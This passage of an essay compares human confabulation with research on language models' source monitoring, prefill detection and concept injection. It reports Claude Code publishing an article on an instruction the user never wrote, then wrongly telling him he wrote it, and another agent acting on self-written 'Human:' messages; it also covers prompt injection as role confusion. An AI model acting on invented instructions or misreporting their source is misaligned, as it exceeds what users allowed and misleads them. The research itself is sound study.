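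Schnider traces the filter to extinction, the ability to learn that something no longer brings the result it once did. Monkeys with damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex lose this ability, and the area contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider proposes that the brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as irrelevant to the present. In recordings from healthy volunteers, the signal appeared 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture, before the volunteers' brains showed signs of recognising the picture at 400 to 600 milliseconds. In Schnider's account, the brain then stores the thought again, this time marked as reality or fantasy, which is something like the label that Johnson and Raye say is missing.

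Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, seems to affect the filter. Healthy volunteers gave more false positives on a difficult filtering task after taking L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

Dalla Barba thinks that confabulation disturbs temporal consciousness, the capacity to experience something as part of one's own past, present or future. He distinguishes this from knowing consciousness, which deals with impersonal facts. Temporal consciousness normally draws on memories of single events, such as yesterday's lunch. A confabulating patient has lost these memories or can't retrieve them, so temporal consciousness draws on habits and repeated events instead, and the patient experiences a routine as something that happened once. For example, a man in hospital who is asked about yesterday may say he went to work. CA may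 likewise have turned the many sore throats of her childhood into the start of her present illness.

The clearest case for this theory is TA, a patient described in *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011). After an aneurysm ruptured in his brain, TA confabulated about his own past and future, where he was, and what the date was. He did not confabulate about impersonal facts, and he could give sensible answers to questions about the public future, such as what medical breakthrough is likely in the next ten years.

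### Telling the three apart

TA's results don't decide between the theories as clearly as La Corte and colleagues suggest. Someone can know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering where they learned it, so poor source monitoring would also leave most impersonal knowledge intact. A broken reality filter could produce false statements about the past, present and future because, according to Schnider, the patient senses every thought as relating to the present.

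Johnson herself supplied some of the evidence against a pure source-monitoring account. In 1997 she and her co-workers compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate, and found that all of them did equally badly at reality monitoring. The study had only one confabulating patient, but the other patients show that people can monitor sources badly without confabulating. The researchers concluded that some other factor must contribute to confabulation.

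Reality filtering has better evidence, at least for patients who act on their confabulations. Schnider designed a picture-recognition task to test the filter. The task separates these patients from others with equally severe amnesia, and patients stop confabulating as their performance on it recovers. Source-memory tests have not predicted this form of confabulation. In another task, patients guessed which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients with reality confusion learned the rule as well as other amnesic patients but were slower to abandon it once it stopped working, as the extinction hypothesis predicts.

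The filtering theory explains little else. Only a fairly small proportion of patients with momentary confabulations fail the filtering task, and most people with the typical orbitofrontal damage never confuse reality for long. Schnider also suggests that source monitoring depends on an earlier filtering step. If so, the two theories may partly describe successive stages of the same process.

Dalla Barba and La Corte object that 200 to 300 milliseconds is too short to verify a memory such as having eaten at a restaurant last night. But Schnider's filter does not verify what a memory contains. It is harder to explain how the brain could know that a memory is irrelevant before it has recognised which memory it is. Dalla Barba and La Corte also object that all monitoring theories assume a little judge in the frontal lobes who can already tell true memories from false ones. That seems unfair to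 Johnson and Raye, whose account needs only a process that weighs detail and effort, and such a process will sometimes get the answer wrong.

The theories differ most clearly on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for forming new memories. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that temporal consciousness depends on it, so a patient with both hippocampi completely destroyed should have amnesia but never confabulate. They list a confabulating patient with this damage as one of the findings that would disprove their model. Schnider replies that hippocampal damage can be maximal in confabulating patients, and cites a case of limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, the inflammation in that case was pronounced on the left but mild on the right.

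Dalla Barba and La Corte also cite a memory test in which people saw some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to think they had seen the repeated items only once, while other amnesic patients did not. This result is the most direct support for the idea that patients mistake routines for single events, though it does little to explain patients such as the one who remembered spy missions.

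### Supplied words and invented words

Source monitoring is the easiest of the three accounts to test in a language model, because an experimenter can control who supplied each piece of text. Dalla Barba defines temporal consciousness by what remembering is like for the person, which leaves nothing to measure in a model. Reality filtering has only a loose counterpart, in a model's use of outdated training knowledge.

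Ranjan and colleagues adapted a reality-monitoring task that psychologists use with people and tested six open models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families on it. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up a second. The model then had to identify whether the second word had been given to it or it had made the word up.

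When the question came straight after the word, all six models attributed their own words correctly every time. A model that always claimed the word as its own would get the same score, so the supplied words are the better test. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, got 94% to 100% of those right, depending on whether it did the whole trial in one reply or in several. The smallest Gemma model fell to 48% in the version with several replies.

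Some of these errors began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. If a model has replaced the supplied word with its own, it is no longer clear where the word came from.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about the pairs' source. In half the runs, they also received feedback after each reply. The table gives average accuracy across all six models.

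| | Supplied words | Self-generated words |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% |
| Feedback | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models now did worse on their own words than on supplied ones. Ranjan and colleagues' analysis suggests that this was because most of the models could barely distinguish the two kinds of word and answered "external" more often. One of the larger Gemma models got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. People doing similar tasks also tend to credit their own words to someone else, but they perform well above chance. Ranjan and colleagues see the result as support for Johnson and Raye, since perceptual detail should help people to recognise outside information after a delay. But both kinds of word reached the models as plain text, with no colours or sounds to remember.

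Feedback removed the gap but didn't make the models more accurate overall, since the average of the two columns is about 57% in both rows. Individual models changed in different ways, and the smallest Gemma model began to give the wrong source systematically. Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7, possibly because the feedback on self-generated words rewarded new words and so encouraged the models to invent when they should have copied. But miscopying doesn't explain the fall in accuracy on supplied words, because with feedback the models got only 53% right even when they had copied the word correctly.

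It is also unclear how much of each conversation the models could still read. Ranjan and colleagues ran them with the program Ollama and left the context length at its default, so the software may have dropped the start of longer conversations. A model would have had to guess about the missing text, because its only options were "internal" and "external". Llama 3.3 distinguished the sources well after both 10 and 20 pairs, so at least its context was probably intact.

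### Speaker labels

If the conversation was complete, the models could check whether the word appeared in the user's message, without inferring anything from the word's qualities. Chat software puts a marker before every message to show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. The main difference between the two kinds of source monitoring is that a model's context carries speaker labels, while human memory, on Johnson and Raye's account, does not. A person who forgets who said something has lost the information or never stored it, but a model can misattribute a statement even when its context still shows who made it.

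A model does not necessarily use the labels that show who wrote each message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in messages labelled as the model's own, the user's or the developer's, and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the model's own messages were clearly distinct from those for the other two kinds. Only seven of those 13 recognised their own messages when asked who had written them, and none of the other 12 did. The recognition test was fairly lenient, since a model passed if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's.

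Li and colleagues then altered the models' activations. In each layer, they found eight directions that best distinguished the model's own messages from the user's. When they replaced the values along those directions with the ones from a user's message, the models stopped claiming their own messages. The reverse change made models claim messages labelled as the user's, though the effect was weak in some models. The edits hardly affected answers to unrelated questions, such as the last number in the message or the product of two numbers. The models therefore seem to rely on an internal mark of ownership that experimenters can fake.

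Whether a model claims its own messages may depend on trivial features of the format. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, normally sees an empty reasoning block before each of its earlier replies. When Li and colleagues removed this block, the probability that the model claimed its own message without first reasoning about it fell from 79% to 10%, even though the speaker label was still there.

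Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by the style of a text than by its label. A model that does this is closer to the person on the train, who has to judge a memory by its qualities, although the model also had the label, which is better evidence.

Labels identify sources only for information in the context. Training gives a model a great deal of general knowledge but no record of which document each fact came from, so when the model says where it learned something, it has to infer the answer much as a person would.

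### Words put in a model's mouth

A speaker label shows whose turn a piece of text is in, but not who wrote it. A prefill puts text the model didn't write into the model's turn, so the label is misleading, and the model can detect the insertion only from other evidence.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), using 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions the model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other answer as the start of the model's reasoning, as the first words of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether all of its previous text was its own.

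Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was, and never disowned text it had written. Four of the eight models detected almost none. These results probably understate the models' ability, because the models had to answer immediately. With the most helpful questioning that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models in advance also increased detection, but it led them to disown more of their own text.

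Style was the strongest cue for the three Claude models. When a different model had rephrased the inserted text, the odds of detection were about five times higher for Opus 4.5 and 23 times higher for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Rephrasing did not affect detection by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was more likely to detect text that went against its usual preference.

This is the closest match to Johnson and Raye's account in any of these experiments. When the label is false, the model has to judge the text by its qualities, and it can go wrong in the way people do when an imagined event is unusually vivid. Text that imitates a model's style well is harder for it to detect. However, an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic suggests that a model can also use its earlier activations to decide whether a prefill was its own.

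Many models returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion, while Opus 4.5 sometimes identified an inserted opening and still continued the opening's argument. Across the models, detection rates had almost no relation to resistance rates. So when a model abandons an inserted opinion, that doesn't show that it detected the insertion.

Wang and colleagues also tried longer and more realistic transcripts, where the models used some poor cues to judge whether a transcript was theirs. Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software-repair session as their own if the repair had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every session of this kind, including most of its own successful ones. When the researchers simply asked models to continue a conversation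 containing a replaced message, nearly all did so without comment.

### The instruction that Claude Code gave itself

The software developer Gareth Dwyer (2026) reports in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* that in January 2026 he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the five worst typos in an article he was writing. The agent listed five real ones. Then a message that Dwyer had not written appeared, saying that the typos were intentional and asking for the article to go live, and the agent published it. When Dwyer asked about the message, the agent answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

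On another occasion, while looking for cheap flights, the agent asked whether it should search again for some missing routes. It then answered as if it were Dwyer, thanking itself and promising to check the remaining routes by hand.

These look like clear failures of source monitoring, followed by false accounts of the source, but whether they are depends on how the software had labelled the messages. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer blames the harness, the software that runs the model and assembles its context. He suspects that it labelled some of the model's internal text as the user's, which would explain why the agent was so sure that Dwyer had written it.

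His explanation doesn't account for why the messages were written in the user's voice, down to the plan to check flights manually. A model's reasoning usually refers to the user in the third person. Even if the harness mislabelled the messages, the model had probably first written them as a prediction of what Dwyer would say. Language models can easily do this because they learn to continue text, and a conversation normally continues with the other person's turn. Chat software usually prevents it by stopping the model as soon as it writes the marker that ends its own turn or opens the user's.

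The same exchange could therefore have come about in at least three ways.

| What happened | Label on the invented message | Was "that was your message" a failure of source monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness filed the model's text under the user's name | User | No, the model read its record correctly |
| The model wrote the user's line inside its own turn | Model | Yes, the model ignored a correct label |
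| The model wrote the marker that opens a user's turn, and the harness failed to stop it | User | Not when it answered, though the model had created the false label itself |

Other reports make a fault confined to Claude Code less likely. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, another company's code editor, described a similar problem in a forum post titled *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. The user was running Claude Opus 4.7, and messages they had not sent appeared in the conversation, including one choosing option B. Dwyer later added that readers had reported the problem with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and that it seemed to occur when a conversation had nearly filled the context window. These reports are anecdotal and may have different causes, but a shared weakness in the models would explain them more simply than the same fault in several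 companies' software.

*Edward James Young's Shortform* reports that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs on its own, wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" between checks and then acted on them. If "Human:" was ordinary text inside the model's own turn, this was the second case in the table, and the model relied on the message's form rather than its label. A commenter suspected instead that the speaker tags had broken and the model was continuing unlabelled text.

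Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly which explanation is right. Its closest statement is an engineering post about other problems with Claude Code, which describes a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so that the agent carried on "increasingly without memory of why" it was doing something. Fortune (2026) quotes a company statement from April that the problems had specific technical causes and that the fixes had shipped. Lost reasoning could explain forgetfulness and repetition, but not a message in the user's voice. The fault does show that the harness can change a model's record of its own past without the user noticing.

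Settling Dwyer's case would require the exact text the model received when it answered him, including the markers between messages. His screenshots show only what the interface displayed, and an interface can show a message under one speaker's name while the model's context attributes it to another. If the context attributed the message to Dwyer, the agent's reply was false but was not a source-monitoring error, because the agent correctly reported the attribution it had been given.

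## Failing to check one's own output

HW, the patient who said he had been married for four months, knew he had grown-up children, so he had the facts he needed to catch his mistake. Someone who has lost track of where an idea came from can still compare it with other things they know and reject it. Psychologists call this self-monitoring, and it can happen before or after the person speaks. A language model has a similar opportunity, since each word it generates is added to its context and becomes part of the input for the next.

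### Two checks on a memory

Moscovitch, his colleague Asaf Gilboa and others propose that people check a memory in two stages. The first is a feeling of rightness, a quick sense that the memory is correct. The second is deliberate verification, which is slower and takes effort. Suppose a friend asks a man where he ate last Tuesday, and he thinks of an Italian restaurant. If the memory feels right, he names the restaurant. If it feels slightly off, he thinks further and may recall that the restaurant is closed on Tuesdays.

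The first stage therefore largely determines whether the second happens. On this account, a confabulating patient's false memory feels strongly right, so he has no reason to verify it. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* uses the psychologist Tim Shallice's list of conditions that trigger deliberate checking: competing ideas that make a mistake likely, uncertainty, and tasks that require people to monitor their own performance. If only one idea comes to mind and it feels right, the first two conditions are absent. The patient may still be able to verify his memories but not do it. The patients in the trial improved within three weeks, which seems too fast for them to have recovered an ability that the injury had destroyed.

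Supporters of the theory place the feeling of rightness in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of patients with brain damage, links confabulation to the back of this region. The review also suggests that Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848, may have confabulated, because his mother said he entertained his nephews and nieces with invented adventures. This is weak evidence, since an uncle who makes up stories for children usually knows they are untrue.

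Brain imaging gives some indirect support. *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring* reports that volunteers who more often mistook imagined items for perceived ones showed a weaker signal in part of this region. The researchers suggest that the region may help mark imagined items as less reliable, possibly through a feeling of rightness, but they say its exact role is unclear.

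Schnider's reality filter, like the feeling of rightness, acts before any deliberate check, but it tests whether a memory matters now rather than whether it is correct. Gilboa and his co-workers gave patients a task that required telling closely similar items apart, and some confabulating patients failed both this task and Schnider's. In healthy volunteers, both tasks produced an electrical signal at the same early moment, but with opposite polarity. Schnider concludes that the two processes are separate and allows that both may contribute to confabulation in some patients.

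### Amnesia plus poor executive function

A simpler theory, which doesn't require a special monitoring system, holds that patients confabulate when they have both amnesia and poor executive function, the abilities people use to plan, hold back a first response and switch between rules. In some patients, executive function has recovered as the confabulations stopped. In mixed groups of people with brain damage, those who confabulate also tend to have executive problems. Neither observation proves that executive problems cause confabulation, because a large frontal injury could produce both.

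Schnider and his colleagues compared patients who acted on their confabulations with equally amnesic patients who did not confabulate. The confabulating patients did no worse on executive tests. This is strong evidence that poor executive function isn't enough to explain behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, though groups this small could have hidden a moderate difference. Poor executive function may still contribute to momentary confabulations.

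The finding is less of a problem for the two-stage theory. In an executive test, the examiner tells the patient what to watch for, which may prompt the check that the patient fails to start on his own. A patient could therefore do well on the test and still never doubt that he is due at work. Writers disagree on whether the two theories are distinct. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* lists Moscovitch among the supporters of the executive theory, while Schnider classes Moscovitch's proposal separately.

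The same distinction matters for models. A model might find an error when told to look for one, yet never mention it unprompted.

### Swapping a word as the model writes

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, changed models' answers while the models were still writing them. Nineteen open models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 simple factual questions such as "what is the capital of Australia?" Whenever a model wrote "the", Cetoli's software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli paired each question with 100 everyday nouns and one phrase, for 10,100 trials per model. The models were not warned or asked whether they had noticed anything.

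Cetoli measured the effect on the models' predictions with surprisal, which is higher when a token is less expected:

s = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to a token, based on all the text before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after each swapped-in word and subtracted the average for the model's undisturbed answer to the same question.

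Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, which means that the typical probability of a token fell to about 94% to 58% of its usual value. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also rose in every model.

Cetoli had three other language models judge whether each reply commented on the odd word, and took the majority verdict. The judges could give a reply several labels. The table shows five of the nineteen models, including those with the highest and lowest scores on each measure.

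| Model | Remarked on the odd word | Incoherent or fixated on the word | Still gave the correct answer | Rise in surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 48% | 0.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13% | 97% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 82% | 28% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 62% | 48% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1% | 79% | 36% | 0.06 |

Fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. Model size did not clearly predict whether a model noticed, and the models with the largest rise in surprisal were not the ones that commented most. Models trained to reason did slightly better than closely related models without that training (42% against 33% in one pair), but two of the three models that commented most had no reasoning mode.

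Replies that tried to explain the odd word usually gave an innocent cause. After "scarf" replaced "the" in its output, Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" to the user's question about the alphabet. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "rowboat" and wrote that it had meant to write "That's all!" Other replies called the word a typo.

These explanations fit the definition of confabulation to different degrees. Calling the word a typo does little more than acknowledge that it is wrong. In the joke and the apology, the model invents an intention behind a word it never chose. The complaint about the user is a different kind of error, because the user's question was still in the context and the model could have checked that it didn't mention a doormat. Cetoli presents these replies as examples and does not count them, so they don't show how often each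 type occurred.

Even the figure for substitution may be too high. Most of the replies in this category came from Qwen2.5-14B, and one that Cetoli quotes says that "cello" had replaced another word in the user's question. In another, Qwen2.5-72B was listing the days of the week and proposed replacing "hammock" with "Sunday", which corrects the list but doesn't report tampering.

But the test was difficult because the software also swapped words in the models' comments about the problem. Qwen2.5-72B's attempt to point out a typo came out as "typo in hammock". Cetoli left "the" unchanged when it directly followed a quotation mark, so that a model could at least name the missing word. The context also contained no record of the swap. A good answer would have been that a stray word had appeared where "the" belonged and that the model could not tell why.

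The rise in surprisal is also weaker evidence of self-monitoring than it looks. Any system that predicts text will become less certain after a nonsensical word, whoever wrote it, and Cetoli did not test odd words in the user's message. Cetoli also made an uneven comparison, between the words just after a swap and the average for a whole normal answer. The word after "the" is often hard to predict anyway, which might explain some of the smaller rises.

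In one swap, Cetoli gave the models a hint by replacing "the" with "Mandela effect", a popular name for a false memory that many people share. Remarks on the odd wording rose from 16% to 22% on average, but incoherent replies also rose, from 78% to 89%. Qwen2.5-72B commented on the wording in only 10% of replies, down from its usual 45%.

Cetoli's models were all small enough to run on a single graphics card, some only when compressed, and none was a frontier model. Stronger models might do better, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with helpful questioning in the prefill experiments by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues.

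### Telling the model to look

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the warning that Cetoli's models did not get. They edited half of the reasoning traces from four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on science and mathematics questions. A model that guessed whether a trace had been edited would therefore be right 50% of the time.

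The models did no better than chance without a warning and only slightly better with one, and the improvement was often not statistically significant. This held for most results on two of the three question sets even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, which suggests that they were looking for general oddities rather than departures from their own style.

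Napa and colleagues also told the models that an edit had been made and what kind it was, then asked them to find it. On one question set, the models located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. Missing a good paraphrase is hardly a failure to check for errors, because it leaves nothing obviously wrong. The irrelevant step is the closest match to Cetoli's "scarf", and the models could often find it once they knew it was there.

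Proprietary frontier models were again missing from the experiment, because their developers do not let outsiders insert text into the reasoning trace.

### Planting a concept in the activations

A model that notices a stray word may simply have read it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for a check that does not depend on reading by changing Claude models' activations without changing the text, a technique called concept injection. For example, he obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording the activations when the model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the activations while the model answered whether it detected an injected "thought" and, if so, what it was about. The prompt had explained that such injections were possible.

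Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong, as happened in one failed trial. In 100 trials without an injection, the regular Claude models never claimed to detect one.

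The model failed in several ways, most often by denying that anything was there. When the concept "ocean" was injected, it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. When "dust" was injected strongly, it reported a faint speck of dust, as if it had seen one. Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly, so a remark that the thought felt "overly intense" may be an embellishment.

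The explanation in the prompt seems to have helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. If he injected the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled answer, it more often claimed, falsely, that it had meant to say the word.

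The model then invented a reason why bread had come to mind. It gave the reason confidently in one of the two conversations Lindsey prints, but in the other the reason was strange and the model backed away from it. Injecting a pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, nor did injecting the right pattern after the prefilled answer. The model therefore seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered to match it.

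This comes close to a false feeling of rightness. The model had a working check, since it usually called the foreign word an accident, and the injection made that check give the wrong result. The case also resembles the shovel in the split-brain experiment. "Bread" was active in the network, so the model had some basis for calling the word intentional, but it had no information showing that a researcher had put the concept there. Lindsey reports how often the model stopped calling the word an accident, but not how often it invented reasons.

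### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey's main score combined noticing an injection with naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored the two separately, repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

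"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things with no relation to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content, then make up the content, and compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

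The timing supports them. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped injecting just before Qwen began to answer, it detected almost as many injections as before but named the right concept much less often at later layers. The injection may therefore have produced the correct names mainly by pushing the model towards the word as it wrote.

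*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tests a strong form of such a push. The researchers wrote the start of the answer, which said that the model had detected an injected thought, and the model supplied only the concept. The model Mamba-3 named the injected word in 49 of 101 cases, and Nemotron did so in 93 of 99. Neither model had to notice anything, because the researchers had already written that part of the answer.

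"Apple" is a poorer confabulation than P.S.'s story about the chicken shed, which fitted the cards he could see. "Apple" fits nothing in the conversation and seems to be a default answer. Qwen gives it a 97% probability when someone just asks it to name a word.

### How a model comes to report an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of the process in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of features (recurring patterns in the network's activity), which they call gates, that push the answer towards "no" by default. Many more features, called evidence carriers, respond to disturbances and turn the gates down. If the disturbance is strong enough, the model can answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the network.

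Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the gates directly. When they injected a concept but reset the leading gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The signal that normally follows a disturbance could therefore cause a false alarm on its own.

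The low rate of false alarms depended on training. Before Gemma had any training as a chatbot, it claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about the same proportion of trials with one. In another open model, OLMo, false alarms dropped to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse replies, not after training on good example replies alone.

Chatbot training also seems to suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of trials in which it both detected and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Both before and after the change, it failed to name the concept correctly in more than half of its detections. Telling a model how introspection might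 work can also raise detection.

### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. By one measure, the model detected injections with up to 97.3% accuracy. But injections also shifted its answers towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and across all the settings this shift was almost identical to the one on the detection question.

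Hahami and colleagues counted a detection when the model leaned further towards "yes" than it did without an injection, so the 97.3% is not a rate of "yes" answers. Their averages suggest that even at the strongest setting the model would still usually have answered "no".

The same model did much better on a question where a general tendency to say "yes" could not help it. When the researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The model had usable information about the disturbance, which the yes-or-no question measured poorly.

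The objection is weaker for larger models but still matters. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions during injections and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked questions closer to the original one. In one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the original question, but at many other layers it was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself, so the detection rates from those layers are not good evidence of self-monitoring.

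In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from injection, and Llama tended to choose injection. The researchers conclude that the models may be reacting to anything unusual, without monitoring their own activations.

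This weakens the case for introspection, but it fits the narrower idea that a model notices something odd and gets the cause wrong. In the trials with an obsessive prompt, the model could read the cause in its context but still gave a different one when it chose injection.

### What counts as noticing

The claim that models register a problem but make up its cause is easy to overstate, because "register" may mean only that the problem leaves a trace in the model's activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify from a model's activations which of nine sentences the researchers had disturbed. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of this training, the model reached 89.6%. The classifier also scored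 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. A disturbance leaves a trace because later computations depend on earlier ones, so a classifier's success doesn't show that the model noticed the disturbance.

A trace can also affect what a model does without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), also from November, injected activation patterns associated with pain into a model. The patterns changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable at the point where it formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without such training, only one question drew more reports than matched control trials did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

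The rise in surprisal that Cetoli measured is another of these traces. It shows that the swapped word affected the next predictions, which was bound to happen. The remarks in up to 46% of replies are better evidence of noticing. The experiments on injected concepts, where Qwen could report a disturbance and then guess "apple", support the claim best. Even there, the researchers had told the model what to look for, and the question prompted it to name something. The autumn 2026 studies used open models, and the newest model Lindsey tested was from 2025, so none of these results shows how today's frontier models behave.

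The model's resemblance to patients is also loose. In the two-stage theory, a confabulating patient has no warning that anything is wrong because the false memory feels right, whereas a model that reports an injection but misnames it does have a warning. A closer human parallel is Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* discusses the view that the impostor is the patient's explanation for a real mismatch in how familiar the person seems.

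## Holding to a false account after correction

Many confabulating patients hold to a false account even after someone tells them it is wrong, and some act on it. Language models also sometimes keep a false answer after a correction, but they also give up correct answers when someone questions them.

### Patients who hear the truth

In Moscovitch's transcript, after HW said his children were adopted to account for their being grown up, the interviewer asked whether this sounded a little strange, and HW laughed and agreed. The interviewer then told him that his record showed a marriage of over thirty years and asked if that sounded more reasonable. HW said no, and that he still believed he had been married for four months. He found the idea of a thirty-year marriage to the same woman very strange.

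When questioned further, HW said that this was his second marriage and that the first had been two years ago. He then gave his age at the first wedding as 50, though he was now 61. He said he had divorced his first wife, and when the interviewer remarked that this would be difficult for a Catholic, he answered that the first marriage had been invalid. The challenges raised more contradictions, which he explained without giving up his claim of four months.

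Moscovitch notes that other patients readily drop the story in deference to the examiner, though they can be harder to dissuade once they have begun to act on it. One man in the study by Nahum and colleagues believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, even though both regularly visited him in hospital. Schnider attributes such cases to the loss of extinction, which would also explain why the retired psychiatrist kept looking for patients she never found.

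Many confabulating patients are also unaware that their memory is impaired. This unawareness is called anosognosia. According to *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease*, the neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term over a century ago for patients who did not know that damage to the right hemisphere had impaired their movement. Clinicians now use it for unawareness of any lost ability. *Visuospatial Neglect* gives the example of stroke patients who no longer attend to the left side of space. When asked how they could miss every target on the left of a page, some reply that they were tired or that the task was boring.

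Memory loss may itself keep people unaware of their impairments. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, review the idea that people with Alzheimer's disease cannot store evidence of their recent failures, so they judge themselves by an older record of what they could do. If that is right, a patient could accept a doctor's correction one day and forget it by the next.

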